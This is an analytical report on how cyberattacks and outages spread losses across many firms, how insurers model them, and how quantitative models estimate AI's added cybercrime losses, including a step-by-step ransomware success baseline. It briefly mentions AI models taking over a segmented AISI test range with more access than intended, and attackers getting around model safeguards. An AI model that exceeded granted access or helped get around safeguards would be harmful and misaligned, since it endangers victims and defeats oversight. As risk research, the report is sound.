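Companies share a great deal of technology. Attackers can exploit a flaw in a common program at thousands of companies, or plant malicious code in an update that a supplier sends to all its customers. If a cloud provider stops working, its customers lose business even if nobody has attacked their own systems. Insurers call the shared technology a single point of failure. *AI Catastrophe Risk*, a paper by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum from the risk-modelling company CyberCube, lists it as one of four components of an accumulation event, along with an attacker, a method of attack and the resulting harm. An accident has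 no attacker but can spread through the same technology.

### The same average with a different worst year

Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance per year of losing $10 million to a cyberattack. The expected annual loss doesn't depend on whether their risks are connected:

**expected annual loss = 1,000 firms × 1% × $10 million = $100 million**

If the risks are independent, about 10 firms suffer an attack in a typical year. The standard deviation is about 3 firms, or $31 million, and the total loss is between $40 million and $160 million in about 96% of years. If instead every firm runs the same program, and a loss can happen only through a flaw in that program, there is no loss in 99% of years and a loss of $10 billion in the other 1%.

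Most real cases are somewhere in between. For example, the firms might be split equally among ten unrelated programs, each with a 1% chance of a failure that affects all its users.

| | Expected annual loss | Chance of a year with no loss | Loss reached in the worst 1% of years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent risks | $100 million | 0.004% | About $180 million |
| Ten programs with 100 firms each | $100 million | 90% | $1 billion |
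| One program for all 1,000 firms | $100 million | 99% | $10 billion |

An insurer covering all 1,000 firms would need to collect $100,000 from each to meet the expected claims in any of the three cases. If the risks were independent, $200 million would be enough to pay every claim in nearly all years. If the firms shared one program, the same amount would cover only 2% of the claims in the bad year.

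### WannaCry and NotPetya

The WannaCry ransomware reached computers in at least 150 countries in May 2017. CBS News' *"WannaCry" ransomware attack losses could reach $4 billion* (2017) reported that the modelling firm Cyence put the potential cost at $4 billion, while other groups expected hundreds of millions. These predictions came before most victims could have known their costs.

The figures are better for one victim, England's National Health Service. The UK health department estimated a cost of £92 million, made up of £19 million in lost output, such as cancelled operations, and £73 million for computer support and repairs (Digital Health, 2018). In *NHS cyber-attacks could delay life-saving care and cost millions*, Alford reports an Imperial College London estimate of almost £6 million, based on reduced activity at the hospitals. Imperial's estimate leaves out computer repairs, which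 explains most of the gap, but the department's figure for lost output alone is still about three times Imperial's.

NotPetya followed on 27 June 2017. Russian military intelligence had planted it in accounting software that most companies operating in Ukraine used for their taxes, and it spread from Ukrainian subsidiaries to multinational companies around the world. Patching gave only partial protection, because NotPetya could collect passwords on an unpatched computer and use them to get into patched ones. It looked like ransomware, but its makers kept no record of the codes needed to unlock the files, so victims could not recover them by paying.

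Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020) give the most careful estimate of NotPetya's cost in *Pirates without Borders*. They searched company filings and newspaper articles for listed firms that NotPetya had hit directly, and found eight with usable data. These firms reported costs ranging from $15 million at the advertising group WPP to $670 million at the drug maker Merck, totalling about $1.8 billion. The shipping company Maersk, which lost $300 million, had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days.

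The researchers then used a database of almost a million trading relationships to identify the eight firms' customers. These customers lost an estimated $7.3 billion in profits, four times as much as the direct victims. The losses were concentrated among customers with few alternative suppliers. The victims' own suppliers had no significant losses, whereas JLR's suppliers were badly affected. One possible reason for the difference is that the database covers mostly large listed companies, and many of JLR's worst-affected suppliers were small.

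Together, the two figures come to about $9.1 billion. That leaves out private companies, public bodies and firms in Ukraine, the country NotPetya hit hardest. But it could overstate the loss to the whole economy, because some of the profits that customers lost probably went to their competitors. An earlier count by the security company Cybereason, which the Council on Foreign Relations cited at the end of 2017, reached only $1.2 billion because it added up what companies had reported by then.

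### The CrowdStrike outage

The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 was an accident. CrowdStrike, whose security software runs on millions of Windows computers, sent out a faulty update that made them crash. It released a fix within about an hour, but the disruption lasted for days, and airlines cancelled or delayed more than 7,000 flights.

Several firms estimated the cost of the CrowdStrike outage within two weeks of it. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) covers the 500 largest US companies by revenue, except Microsoft. *A Closer Look* (2024), from the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, gives the broker's estimate and those of two modelling firms. Carrier Management (2024) reports a minimum estimate from PCS, which tracks catastrophe losses for insurers.

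| Estimate by | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Parametrix | $5.4 billion | Direct losses of Fortune 500 companies |
| Parametrix | $0.54–1.08 billion | The insured part of those losses |
| Guidewire Cyence | $1–3 billion | Economic losses |
| CyberCube | $0.37–1.4 billion | Insured losses |
| Guy Carpenter | $0.3–1 billion | Insured losses |
| PCS | At least $0.25 billion | Insured losses |

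The estimates of insured losses are fairly close, but the two estimates of economic losses are hard to reconcile. Parametrix's figure for 499 American companies is almost twice the top of Cyence's range. Parametrix concluded from its monitoring of online services and a financial model that the outage affected 124 of the companies, at an average cost of $44 million each. It left out the effect on businesses that depend on those companies, so its figure for the whole economy would be higher still. Parametrix also sells insurance against this type of outage, so it has a reason to draw attention to uninsured losses.

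Guy Carpenter started with simulated events from existing catastrophe models and adjusted them for the length of the outage, the number of CrowdStrike users and the lack of an attacker. It counted only the cost of interrupted business, since nobody had stolen data or demanded a ransom. It estimated that the outage affected less than 1% of companies with cyber insurance. Even so, Actuarial Post's *Over USD1bn estimated insured losses from CrowdStrike event* reports that the outage could be the largest single loss in the 20-year history of dedicated cyber insurance.

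### The Microsoft outage of November 2026

Microsoft 365, which many companies use for email and documents, failed on 12 November 2026 after a technical problem during a network upgrade. The severe disruption lasted about 18 hours and the whole event about 38. *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M* (Howard, 2026) collects estimates of the insured losses. CyberCube thought they would most likely be under $100 million, with an upper limit of $350 million. The credit rating agency Morningstar DBRS estimated $300 million to $500 million, and the insurance broker Acrisure estimated $700 million.

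The disagreement is mostly about which losses insurers will have to pay for. Insurers usually start paying for this type of failure only after a waiting period of 8 to 12 hours, and the outage lasted longer. But many policies don't cover an accidental failure at an outside provider, and a company that switched to phone calls for a day may have lost little revenue. Daly (2026), in *Why Microsoft Outage Will Test Cyber Insurance Policies*, expects complex disputes over claims.

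ASIS International's *Global Catastrophic Malware Attack Would Be Shocking, Not Impossible, Study Suggests* reports on a survey in which experts thought that losing its most critical cloud provider for one day could cost a company 1% of its annual revenue. A loss of nearly four days' sales might be realistic for an online shop whose website goes down, but it seems far too high for a company that lost only its email. None of these figures is an estimate of the total loss from an attack on many organisations.

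### Insured losses and total losses

Insurance covers only a small part of the losses from a large event. A company usually pays the first part of any loss itself, and its policy stops paying at a limit. Swiss Re's *Building a sustainable cyber market in the AI era* puts the average limit for large companies at about $120 million in the US and $90 million in Europe. Over the past five years, about ten losses a year have exceeded $120 million.

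If each of the eight firms in the NotPetya attack had held a policy with a $120 million limit that paid from the first dollar, insurers would have paid $747 million. That is 41% of the firms' own losses, but only about 8% of the $9.1 billion that the firms and their customers lost together. The customers could have claimed only if their own policies covered a failure at a supplier. Some policies also exclude acts of war, which could lead to disputes over an attack by a foreign state.

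The insurance industry also has limited money for such events. Insurers are on track to collect $16.4 billion in cyber premiums worldwide in 2026, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance at a Crossroads* (2026). They also hold capital and buy cover from reinsurers, which insure insurance companies. S&P Global's *Soft Market, Hard Reality* points out that a large share of cyber risk ends up with reinsurers. Reinsurance spreads the cost of separate attacks well, but in an accumulation event many insurers would claim from the same reinsurers at once.

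Anthropic says in its prospectus for investors that its potential risks are bigger than the insurance industry, according to *Anthropic's IPO warning on AI catastrophe risk is "a signal"* (Sellers, 2026). A prospectus has to warn investors about remote dangers, so the warning is little evidence of how likely they are.

### Published scenarios

No past event comes close to the worst that insurers fear, so they rely on scenarios. The London insurance market Lloyd's (2023) worked with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies to model an attack on a major payments system. Carrier Management (2023) reports Guy Carpenter's estimates of insured losses from extreme events in general. CyberCube's *Cyber Insurance in the Age of Claude Mythos* (2026) concerns the loss ratio, which is claims as a percentage of premiums. The dollar amounts for CyberCube below assume that its percentages apply to all $16.4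 billion of premiums.

| Source | What happens | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lloyd's | Payments attack, least severe version | 1 in 30 years | $2.2 trillion in lost output over five years |
| Lloyd's | Payments attack, most severe version | 1 in 1,000 years | $16 trillion in lost output over five years |
| Guy Carpenter | Extreme cyber event | 1 in 50 years | $5.5–24.4 billion in insured losses |
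| Guy Carpenter | Extreme cyber event | 1 in 200 years | $15.6–33.4 billion in insured losses |
| CyberCube | Loss ratio 10 points above plan | 25% in a year | About $1.6 billion in extra claims |
| CyberCube | Loss ratio 20 points above plan | 10% in a year | About $3.3 billion in extra claims |

The best-known figure from Lloyd's is $3.5 trillion, an average of its three severity levels weighted by their probabilities. Lloyd's also gives an expected loss of $140 billion, which is the $3.5 trillion multiplied by a total probability of about 4%. But it isn't clear what period that probability covers. Lloyd's describes the 3.32% chance of the least severe version as a probability over five years, but also as "1 in 30-year", which would mean about 3.3% every year. Depending on which is right, the expected loss is either $28 billion or $140 billion a year.

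The probabilities are also hard to reconcile with Guy Carpenter's. If insurance covered even 10% of a $2.2 trillion loss, insurers would owe $220 billion, nine times the top of Guy Carpenter's range for a 1-in-50-year event. Policies often exclude failures of basic infrastructure, so the insured share could be far below 10%. If it isn't, at least one of the probabilities must be badly wrong.

Lloyd's estimate that such an attack would happen once every 30 years is probably too high. The least severe version of its scenario would cost about 240 times as much as the $9.1 billion estimate for NotPetya. The Lloyd's report, *Counting the economic cost*, also explains why such an attack would be difficult: most payment companies run their own software, different kinds of payment use separate systems, and staff deal with partial failures every day. The scenario is more useful for showing how an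 interruption to payments would spread through the economy, with a full recovery by the third year, than for estimating how often one will occur.

Guy Carpenter's ranges come from three commercial models applied to an invented set of insurance policies. Coalition, an insurer with a competing model, argues that describing companies by location and revenue, rather than by the technology they use, can distort or even inflate the results. This seems fair, because two companies of the same size in the same city may share no important software. The three models' estimates also differ more for a 1-in-50-year event than for a 1-in-200-year one.

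CyberCube's figures include years in which ordinary attacks become more common or more expensive, so they aren't estimates for a single catastrophe. CyberCube's newer *AI Catastrophe Risk* describes ways AI could cause losses at many companies, including through a flawed or compromised AI model they all depend on, but gives no loss figures.

### What AI could change

AI could make an accumulation event more likely by finding more flaws in widely used software such as PHP. If AI raised the chance of a $10 billion event in the invented example from 1% to 2% a year, the expected annual loss would double to $200 million. But the chance of a decade without such an event would fall only from 90% to 82%.

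Exploiting several flaws at once would also weaken the protection that comes from companies using different software. If five flaws were each present at 20% of companies, independently of one another, an attacker who could exploit all five could reach 67% of companies. Researchers in 2026 also studied worms (programs that copy themselves from computer to computer) that use AI to adapt to the systems they reach.

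If AI lets attackers run thousands of different attacks in parallel, losses could rise at many companies in the same year even without a shared flaw. In the invented example, raising every firm's separate risk from 1% to 5% would produce losses of about $500 million in a typical year. This is far less than $10 billion, but the losses would recur every year until defences improved. CyberCube cites a precedent from 2019, when US insurers' loss ratios rose by an average of 30 points after criminals began renting ransomware to one another. Parallel attacks could also slow each recovery, since many victims would need the same outside investigators at the same time.

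Guy Carpenter warned in 2024 that insurers should worry more about mid-size catastrophes, which it calls "Kitty Cats", and less about a single enormous one. It counted five between May 2023 and July 2024, including the attack on Change Healthcare and the CrowdStrike outage. Together, such events could cost insurers more than 10% of a year's premiums, about as much as they would expect to lose from a single very large event.

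AI also creates new shared dependencies. Laux and colleagues note that a few AI models now support thousands of organisations, and that AI-assisted programming could spread the same code libraries more widely. An insurer that scans a company's systems can tell that the company uses Claude, but not whether it uses Claude to draft emails or to approve payments. Insurers therefore don't know how much they would owe if the model failed. The Casualty Actuarial Society suggests that actuaries revisit the frequency of such events in their catastrophe models, particularly at shared providers such as Amazon Web Services.

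### Why such events have been rare

No self-spreading attack has matched NotPetya in the nine years since 2017, which is encouraging but only weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of another one had been 10% each year, there would still have been a 39% chance of nine years without one.

There are also good reasons to expect such attacks to be uncommon. Most criminals want to be paid, but a gang that locked the computers of a million companies at once couldn't negotiate with them all. It would also attract the attention of every major government. States can usually do more with quiet access to a few chosen networks, and an attack that spreads by itself may hit its maker's own country or allies.

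Many companies also do not use the technology that fails. CrowdStrike served nearly 60% of the Fortune 500, but the outage disrupted only about 25% of them. Software companies had relatively little trouble because many of their cloud systems run on Linux. In the survey ASIS International reported, experts estimated that good basic security makes an organisation 50% to 80% less likely to suffer in a widespread malware attack.

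AI weakens some of these protections more than others. WannaCry and NotPetya both relied on a tool that the US National Security Agency had developed and hackers had leaked. AI agents that can build such tools make them less scarce, so more groups could cause an event of this size, including some that don't care about being paid. Having more capable attackers also makes accidents more likely, such as NotPetya's spread far beyond its Ukrainian targets. But AI doesn't make a worldwide attack more profitable for an ordinary criminal.

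### Weaknesses in shared cryptography

Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret and proves who sent it, may be the most widely shared technology. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI in which they reported that each company's researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. The researchers found them while testing unreleased models.

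These flaws are in the mathematics, so they affect every program that uses the same method, even if its programmers made no mistakes. Organisations can't remove them by patching individual programs and have to replace the method. The companies say that the US government's newer standards, designed to resist quantum computers, rely on different mathematics and don't have these weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

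OpenAI and Anthropic say their findings pose no immediate threat to the public. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, takes the statement as a strong sign that no cryptographic catastrophe is imminent. Three days earlier, the US government had given mixed assessments. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026), three federal bodies said in a joint notice that there was no immediate and widespread threat, while the National Security Agency, in a notice of its own, called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Both assessments could be right if the danger is mainly to government secrets that have to stay secret for many years.

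Nobody outside the small group that knows the details can estimate the possible loss, because the companies haven't named the affected methods or published how they found the weaknesses. The public doesn't know, for example, whether the weaknesses affect the signatures that prove who owns a bitcoin. If they do, an attacker who exploits them might be able to steal coins directly. If they affect only a method that few systems still use, the main cost will be replacing it.

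Secrecy gives defenders time, but two companies found such weaknesses separately, so others may too. Anthropic acknowledges that American laboratories aren't the only ones doing this research. Organisations that don't know where they use the old methods will also be slower to move to new standards. In October, many didn't know where they used PHP, and cryptography is in far more products.

### Planning for an event without a precedent

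Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, proposes that the US government require insurers to estimate the cost of hypothetical AI disasters, as it already does for terrorist attacks. If every insurer estimated the cost of the same event, regulators could add up the estimates and see whether the industry had promised more than it could pay. The estimates wouldn't provide reliable probabilities, as the Lloyd's scenario shows.

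Governments are also preparing to rehearse such an event. In October 2026, the finance ministers of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, approved tabletop exercises on AI-driven cyberattacks against banks, according to *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm* (Sellers, 2026). In a tabletop exercise, officials talk through their decisions in an imaginary crisis without touching real systems. They might discover, for example, that several banks plan to switch to the same backup provider, a problem that would cost the banks much less to fix before an attack than during one.

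## What do risk models predict for yearly losses?

Insurers' scenarios cover rare events that hit many companies at once, but a few researchers have tried to estimate how much AI adds to yearly losses from more ordinary attacks. In the most detailed attempt, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Murray, Quarks and colleagues applied SaferAI's four-factor formula to nine kinds of attack and found that the AI of 2025 raised expected losses in seven of them. They advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers because the method is new and partly experimental. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper, counts SaferAI's work among the few publications the field can build on.

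### The nine scenarios

| Attackers | Attack |
|---|---|
| Lone amateurs | Phishing to redirect a company's payments |
| One to three criminals | Stealing data and threatening to publish it |
| One to three criminals | Stealing login details to sell to other criminals |
| Gangs of about ten | Flooding a company's systems with traffic |
| Gangs of about ten | Ransomware against small and medium-sized firms |
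| Gangs of about ten | Ransomware against large companies |
| Leading state hackers | Sabotage of a regional power network |
| Leading state hackers | Sabotage of a major power network |
| A top state's best unit | Stealing designs from a weapons maker |

The researchers kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to help attackers noticeably, so "seven of nine" doesn't estimate the share of cybercrime that AI makes worse. They also defined each scenario narrowly to make it easier to estimate, so adding up all nine wouldn't give a worldwide total.

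### A year of ransomware without AI

Murray and colleagues published one of their baselines, the estimates without AI, in full. It covers ransomware against firms with 75 to 250 employees. The gang exploits a flaw in a system that faces the internet, copies the firm's files and then encrypts them. Nine steps can fail:

| Step | Chance of success without AI |
|---|---|
| Getting in | 60% |
| Running malicious code | 50% |
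| Gaining higher privileges | 70% |
| Exploring the network | 85% |
| Moving to other machines | 65% |
| Collecting files | 90% |
| Keeping contact with the malware | 90% |
| Sending the files out | 85% |
| Encrypting the firm's systems | 80% |

The product rule combines them:

**chance of success = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2) × …**

The result is 6.4%. Each probability has to be conditional on the earlier steps because the chance of success at one step can depend on whether the earlier ones succeeded. Suppose half of all firms have such poor security that two steps always work, and at the other half both always fail. Each step works at 50% of firms, and so does the whole attack, because the second step always works where the first one did. Using the conditional probability for the second step gives the correct figure (50% × 100% = 50%), while multiplying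 the two overall rates gives only 25%.

The other factors depend on long chains of assumptions. To count the gangs, the researchers started with 700 groups and individuals that carry out attacks with rented ransomware. They assumed that 200 of these are gangs of about ten people, 80 of the 200 attack firms of this size, 32 of the 80 both steal and encrypt files, and about 10 of the 32 get in by exploiting flaws. If each of those four shares were 1.5 times as large, the count would be five times as high.

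The study assumes 200 attempts per gang per year, a compromise between three calculations. One of these starts from records of successful attacks and gives 350, but it assumes that about 10% of attempts succeed. With the study's own success rate of 6.4%, the same records imply about 550 attempts, which is above its high estimate of 500. Using 550 attempts instead of 200 would alone nearly triple the estimated loss.

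A successful attack costs the victim an estimated $815,000. Recovery accounts for $650,000, and the other $165,000 is the average ransom across all victims, assuming 30% pay $550,000 each. Multiplying the four factors gives losses of about $102 million a year.

The researchers checked their ransom estimate against known payments. If all ransomware criminals earned as much per person as these gangs, they would collect about $600 million a year. The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis counted $813 million in ransom payments in 2024. This suggests the estimate is about the right size, but the check covers only ransoms, which are a fifth of the damage in this scenario.

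Better data would be hard to find because criminals don't publish their failed attacks. *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* (2026) notes that researchers and industry still mostly estimate the likelihood of cyber losses qualitatively.

### From benchmark scores to losses

The study then estimates how AI changes each factor, using the benchmarks Cybench and BountyBench as indicators of AI ability. An expert sees a task from one benchmark and estimates, for example, how many gangs would attack small firms if AI could solve that task and all the easier ones.

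Some of these links are weak. Cybench tasks also serve as the indicator for ransom negotiations, although solving a cryptography puzzle is little evidence of an ability to persuade a company to pay. The researchers acknowledge that neither benchmark suits this step well.

The loss estimates cover two levels of AI ability. The first matches the best AI of 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the Cybench tasks it attempted and an OpenAI agent found 12.5% of the flaws in BountyBench. The second would allow an AI to reliably solve both benchmarks.

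The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine gave estimates for the small-firm ransomware scenario. Each had to make 50 estimates, giving a best guess, a low and a high value, and their confidence that the truth lay within that range. They then discussed their reasons in a workshop and estimated again. Repeating this for every scenario would have taken too long, so the researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five experts, such as a malware analyst and a network defender, for all nine scenarios.

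A Monte Carlo simulation then combined the estimates by repeated random sampling. In each round, it picked an expert at random, drew a value for each factor from that expert's range and multiplied the values. Drawing every factor from the same expert affects the average result. Suppose one expert thinks AI doubles all four factors and another thinks it changes none of them. Their totals are 16 times and 1 times the baseline, which average 8.5 times. Averaging each factor across the two experts first would give 1.5 for each, and multiplying those four averages gives only about 5.1 times the baseline.

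The result is a range of possible values for the expected annual loss. The range reflects the experts' uncertainty about the average year, not how much losses would vary from year to year. A company would need a different calculation to estimate its chance of losing more than $10 million next year.

### Three kinds of uplift

Murray and colleagues distinguish between better attacks, more attacks and attacks on bigger victims. The first two have simple formulas:

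**efficacy uplift = probability of success with AI ÷ probability of success without AI**

**volume uplift = (groups × attempts per group) with AI ÷ (groups × attempts per group) without AI**

Target uplift means that AI lets attackers take on larger, richer or better-defended victims. There is no formula for it, so the study compares the scenarios for small and large victims.

Each factor's share of a rise in losses is harder to determine, because it depends on the order in which the factors are counted. In the invented example in which AI raised the yearly loss from $100 million to $450 million, attempts doubled, and the success rate and the damage per successful attack each rose by half. The rise in damage adds $50 million if it is counted first, but $150 million if it is counted last, after the other two factors have tripled the loss.

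Logarithms solve this problem because they turn multiplication into addition, so each factor contributes the same amount in any order:

| Factor | Multiplied by | Natural logarithm | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 2 | 0.693 | 46% |
| Probability of success | 1.5 | 0.405 | 27% |
| Damage per success | 1.5 | 0.405 | 27% |
| Total | 4.5 | 1.504 | 100% |

The study applies the same method to its four factors, and a factor that falls gets a negative share. The shares don't show how large the total increase is, so attempts could account for 46% of a very small rise.

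### What the models found

With 2025 AI, expected losses rose in every scenario except espionage and ransomware against large companies, where they fell. The simulated experts argued that AI tools would hinder or mislead skilled attackers. But they also tended to give narrower ranges than the baseline, with fewer very high values, which lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same. The falls are therefore weak evidence that AI made those attacks less harmful.

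Phishing had the largest predicted increase at this level, mainly because AI could already write personalised emails and research their recipients, neither of which requires a software flaw. Predicted losses were considerably higher when AI could solve both benchmarks than with 2025 AI.

No single factor explained the increases in every scenario. The number of attempts per group was never the largest contributor, because the simulated experts expected the risk of arrest and a lack of infrastructure to limit attackers. Some of the human experts thought AI could save ransomware gangs a lot of time, since gangs spend most of their time on technical work. The NCSC's more recent account, in which AI mostly increases the volume of attacks, fits these human experts' view better than the simulated experts' view. However, volume would also rise if there were more attackers, each making the same number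 of attempts.

The ransomware scenarios showed little sign of target uplift. The number of gangs attacking small firms grew, while the number attacking large ones hardly changed. The results for power networks were mixed. More groups attacked large networks, but successful attacks increased less on large networks than on small ones.

The rough totals below for small-firm ransomware come from multiplying the simulated experts' most likely values, as in the baseline, rather than from the study's random sampling. They assume no change in the success rates of the four steps that already worked at least 85% of the time.

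| | Without AI | 2025 AI | Both benchmarks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 17.7 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Probability of success | 6.4% | 10.4% | 13.2% |
| Damage per success | $815,000 | $915,000 | $947,000 |
| Yearly loss | About $104 million | About $250 million | About $550 million |

By this rough calculation, 2025 AI multiplies the loss by 2.4, and an AI that solves both benchmarks multiplies it by 5.3. The first total differs slightly from the study's $102 million because the study rounded the damage to $0.8 million.

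The random sampling shows how uncertain these amounts are. With 2025 AI, 90% of the results lie between $9 million and $1.75 billion, and the most likely value is $103 million. With both benchmarks solved, the range is $30 million to $2.9 billion, and the most likely value is $196 million. The $102 million baseline is calculated differently, by multiplying the most likely value of each factor, so its closeness to $103 million doesn't mean that AI adds almost nothing. The $103 million is the most likely value of the whole product, which can be much lower than the product of the most likely values when many of the factors have long tails of low values.

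### Human and simulated experts

The human experts expected much larger increases than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. The two groups agreed fairly well on probabilities, differing by less than 6% on average. But the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. Because these quantities are multiplied together, the total would be 97% lower if the estimates of gangs, attempts and damage were each 70% lower, even with identical probabilities.

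The human estimates were also more uncertain, and increasingly so at higher levels of AI ability. Their average was higher than the middle half of the results, so a minority of very high values strongly influenced it. The simulated experts agreed with one another more, but that isn't a good reason to trust them, since all five were the same AI model.

The human estimates also had problems. One expert apparently didn't take the baseline into account and gave a value three times lower, and another gave the same answer for every task, regardless of difficulty. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows that a much larger panel is possible, with 272 experts from 37 countries, although it asked them about the severity of broad categories of risk. A larger panel would reduce the influence of any one person, but it wouldn't provide the missing evidence on how a benchmark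 score translates into crime.

The experts' reasons are often more useful than their numbers. Several doubted that AI would create many new ransomware gangs, because the main barrier for newcomers is being accepted by an established ransomware operation, not technical skill. One such operation, LockBit, asked for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others replied that newcomers could work alone with old ransomware code, but victims may not take threats from a gang with no reputation seriously.

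The effects may also be small because many steps of an attack already work well against small firms. Even if AI made the five less reliable steps succeed every time, the success rate could rise only from 6.4% to about 59%, or ninefold. If AI perfected only the step of moving between machines, the rate would rise by about half. Any larger increase in losses would have to come from more attacks or more damage per successful attack.

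### Has the model aged?

Newer AI systems have undermined some of the reasons for low estimates. One human expert argued that AI would hardly help attackers gain higher privileges unless it could find zero-days, which GPT-6 Astra could do by September 2026. The simulated experts thought that dividing a network into separate sections would stop intruders no matter how capable the AI was. The Astra models have since taken over the research section of AISI's Zero Energy range, which was divided this way, although they started with more access than AISI intended and faced no security team.

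Cybench can no longer distinguish between the best models, so the study's higher level of ability is now more relevant for factors that depend on that benchmark. It is less clear which level applies to factors that depend on BountyBench, because the score researchers still cited in July 2026, 5 out of 47 flaws, matches the 2025 result that SaferAI used and does not cover models released since. Neither benchmark tests a complete intrusion, which the best models can now carry out in simulations.

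These changes suggest that the estimates are too low, but two of the study's assumptions tend to make them too high. First, it assumes that defenders don't respond. If defenders used AI to cut an attacker's chances of getting in and of running malicious code by a third each, the probability of success with both benchmarks solved would fall from 13.2% to 5.9%, which is lower than without AI. The loss would still be more than twice the baseline because there would be more gangs and more attempts.

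Second, the study assumes that every attacker can use AI without restrictions. If only 30% of otherwise identical gangs could, a 5.3-fold increase in losses would shrink to about 2.3-fold. Murray and colleagues made this assumption because attackers could still get around the safeguards on the best models, and they suggest adding attackers' access to AI to the formula as safeguards improve.

The model is least suited to accumulation events. It multiplies average numbers of separate attacks, so it cannot represent one flaw that causes losses at thousands of firms in the same week. The experts were also estimating averages, and few people can intuitively factor in a disaster that might happen once in a century. Such events need separate models. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page lists reports from July 2026 on AI-enabled worms and on attacks against the US power grid. In the power grid report,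 Matthew van der Merwe puts the catastrophic case at a week-long blackout for around 100 million people, about 10,000 times as disruptive as any recorded cyberattack on a grid.

Murray and colleagues think their results can be used to compare risks and set priorities, but not to make decisions that depend on the exact values. That seems right, although even the comparisons between scenarios rely almost entirely on simulated experts.

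### Estimates for the whole world

*Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report for the research organisation GovAI, provides a baseline for estimating global losses. It reviews 27 earlier estimates and bases its own on surveys of victims and data on security spending. It estimates that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Individuals lose about $200 billion of this, businesses lose or spend about $200 billion because of attacks, and another $100 billion goes on defence.

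This total is much broader than the cost of attacks that exploit software flaws. It includes online fraud, which probably makes up most of what individuals lose. It also counts money spent on prevention, so a company that avoids an attack by buying better security still adds to the total. But it leaves out business lost while systems are down, which was the largest part of the estimated cost of the JLR attack.

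Lukosiute and colleagues calculate what various AI-driven increases would add to yearly losses, but they don't forecast how large the increase will be. A 20% rise would add $100 billion a year, a 2% rise $10 billion and a 0.2% rise $1 billion. They also think AI could reduce losses overall if it helps defenders more than attackers.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $67.9 billion a year to losses, an increase of nearly 14%. They adapted SaferAI's method and started from the $500 billion. Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to the public, so the estimate describes a hypothetical release. It is a single figure based on the researchers' own assumptions, and they offer it as an illustration, not as a forecast.

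About $49.7 billion of the increase comes from phishing, fake payment requests and common malware. The remaining $18.3 billion comes from more skilled attackers, whose success the researchers estimated partly from Mythos Preview's results on The Last Ones. On these assumptions, the ability to break into company networks accounts for at most about a quarter of the increase.

The estimate leaves out AI's help to defenders. Anterola and colleagues tested how much this matters by assuming that defensive AI prevents part of the increase from the simpler attacks:

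| Share of the simpler attacks' added harm that defenders prevent | Added yearly losses |
|---|---|
| None | $67.9 billion |
| 25% | $55.5 billion |
| 50% | $43.1 billion |
| 75% | $30.7 billion |

The baseline matters even more, because the result is proportional to it. The lower end of Lukosiute and colleagues' interval would reduce the $67.9 billion to about $13.6 billion, and the upper end would raise it to about $136 billion. The model could also underestimate losses because it treats extra attacks as a percentage of today's number. If agents can run attacks by themselves, the number of attacks may depend more on the agents than on how many criminals there are.

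Anterola and colleagues mainly studied when a model needs stronger safeguards. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release would allow. They don't show that any existing restriction cuts access that far.

AI developers have mostly set limits in units other than losses. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), the AI company Magic sets its limit at a tenfold reduction in the cost of attacks, and OpenAI once proposed a doubling of an operator's productivity but later dropped it. Neither measure converts directly into losses, because an attacker still has to get paid.

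### Could anyone tell whether a forecast was right?

One advantage of numerical predictions is that events can prove them wrong. Murray and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a tenfold increase in damage. If recorded losses then stay the same, people know they should review the model.

This works less well for smaller increases. Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that the data are too incomplete to show a gradual rise caused by AI. If losses rose from $500 billion to $568 billion, as in Anterola and colleagues' main estimate, both totals would be well inside the interval for today's losses. Changes in reporting could easily hide the difference or produce one of the same size. Lukosiute and colleagues therefore suggest looking for more direct signs, such as AI-written code in malware, discussions of AI tools on criminal forums and changes in how many people fraud operations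 employ.

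## Have attacks and losses risen so far?

By early December 2026 there were reports of more attacks that used AI, but little evidence that losses had risen. Most figures on losses end in 2025, before any AI model had taken over a whole simulated network, so they provide a baseline but can't be used to measure the effect of 2026 models. Reports from the second half of 2026 mostly count incidents without estimating losses.

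### From June to November 2026

On 22 June 2026, the heads of the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI would fundamentally change both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote in the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). CyberScoop noted that the statement cited no specific secret sources for this, so it is best read as a forecast by well-informed people.

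| Date (2026) | What officials had seen | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September | Record numbers of patches, but no comparable rise in attacks | Martin |
| 3 November | Still no rise in exploitation to match the surge in discovered flaws | Martin |
| 24 November | "A marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September | Martin |

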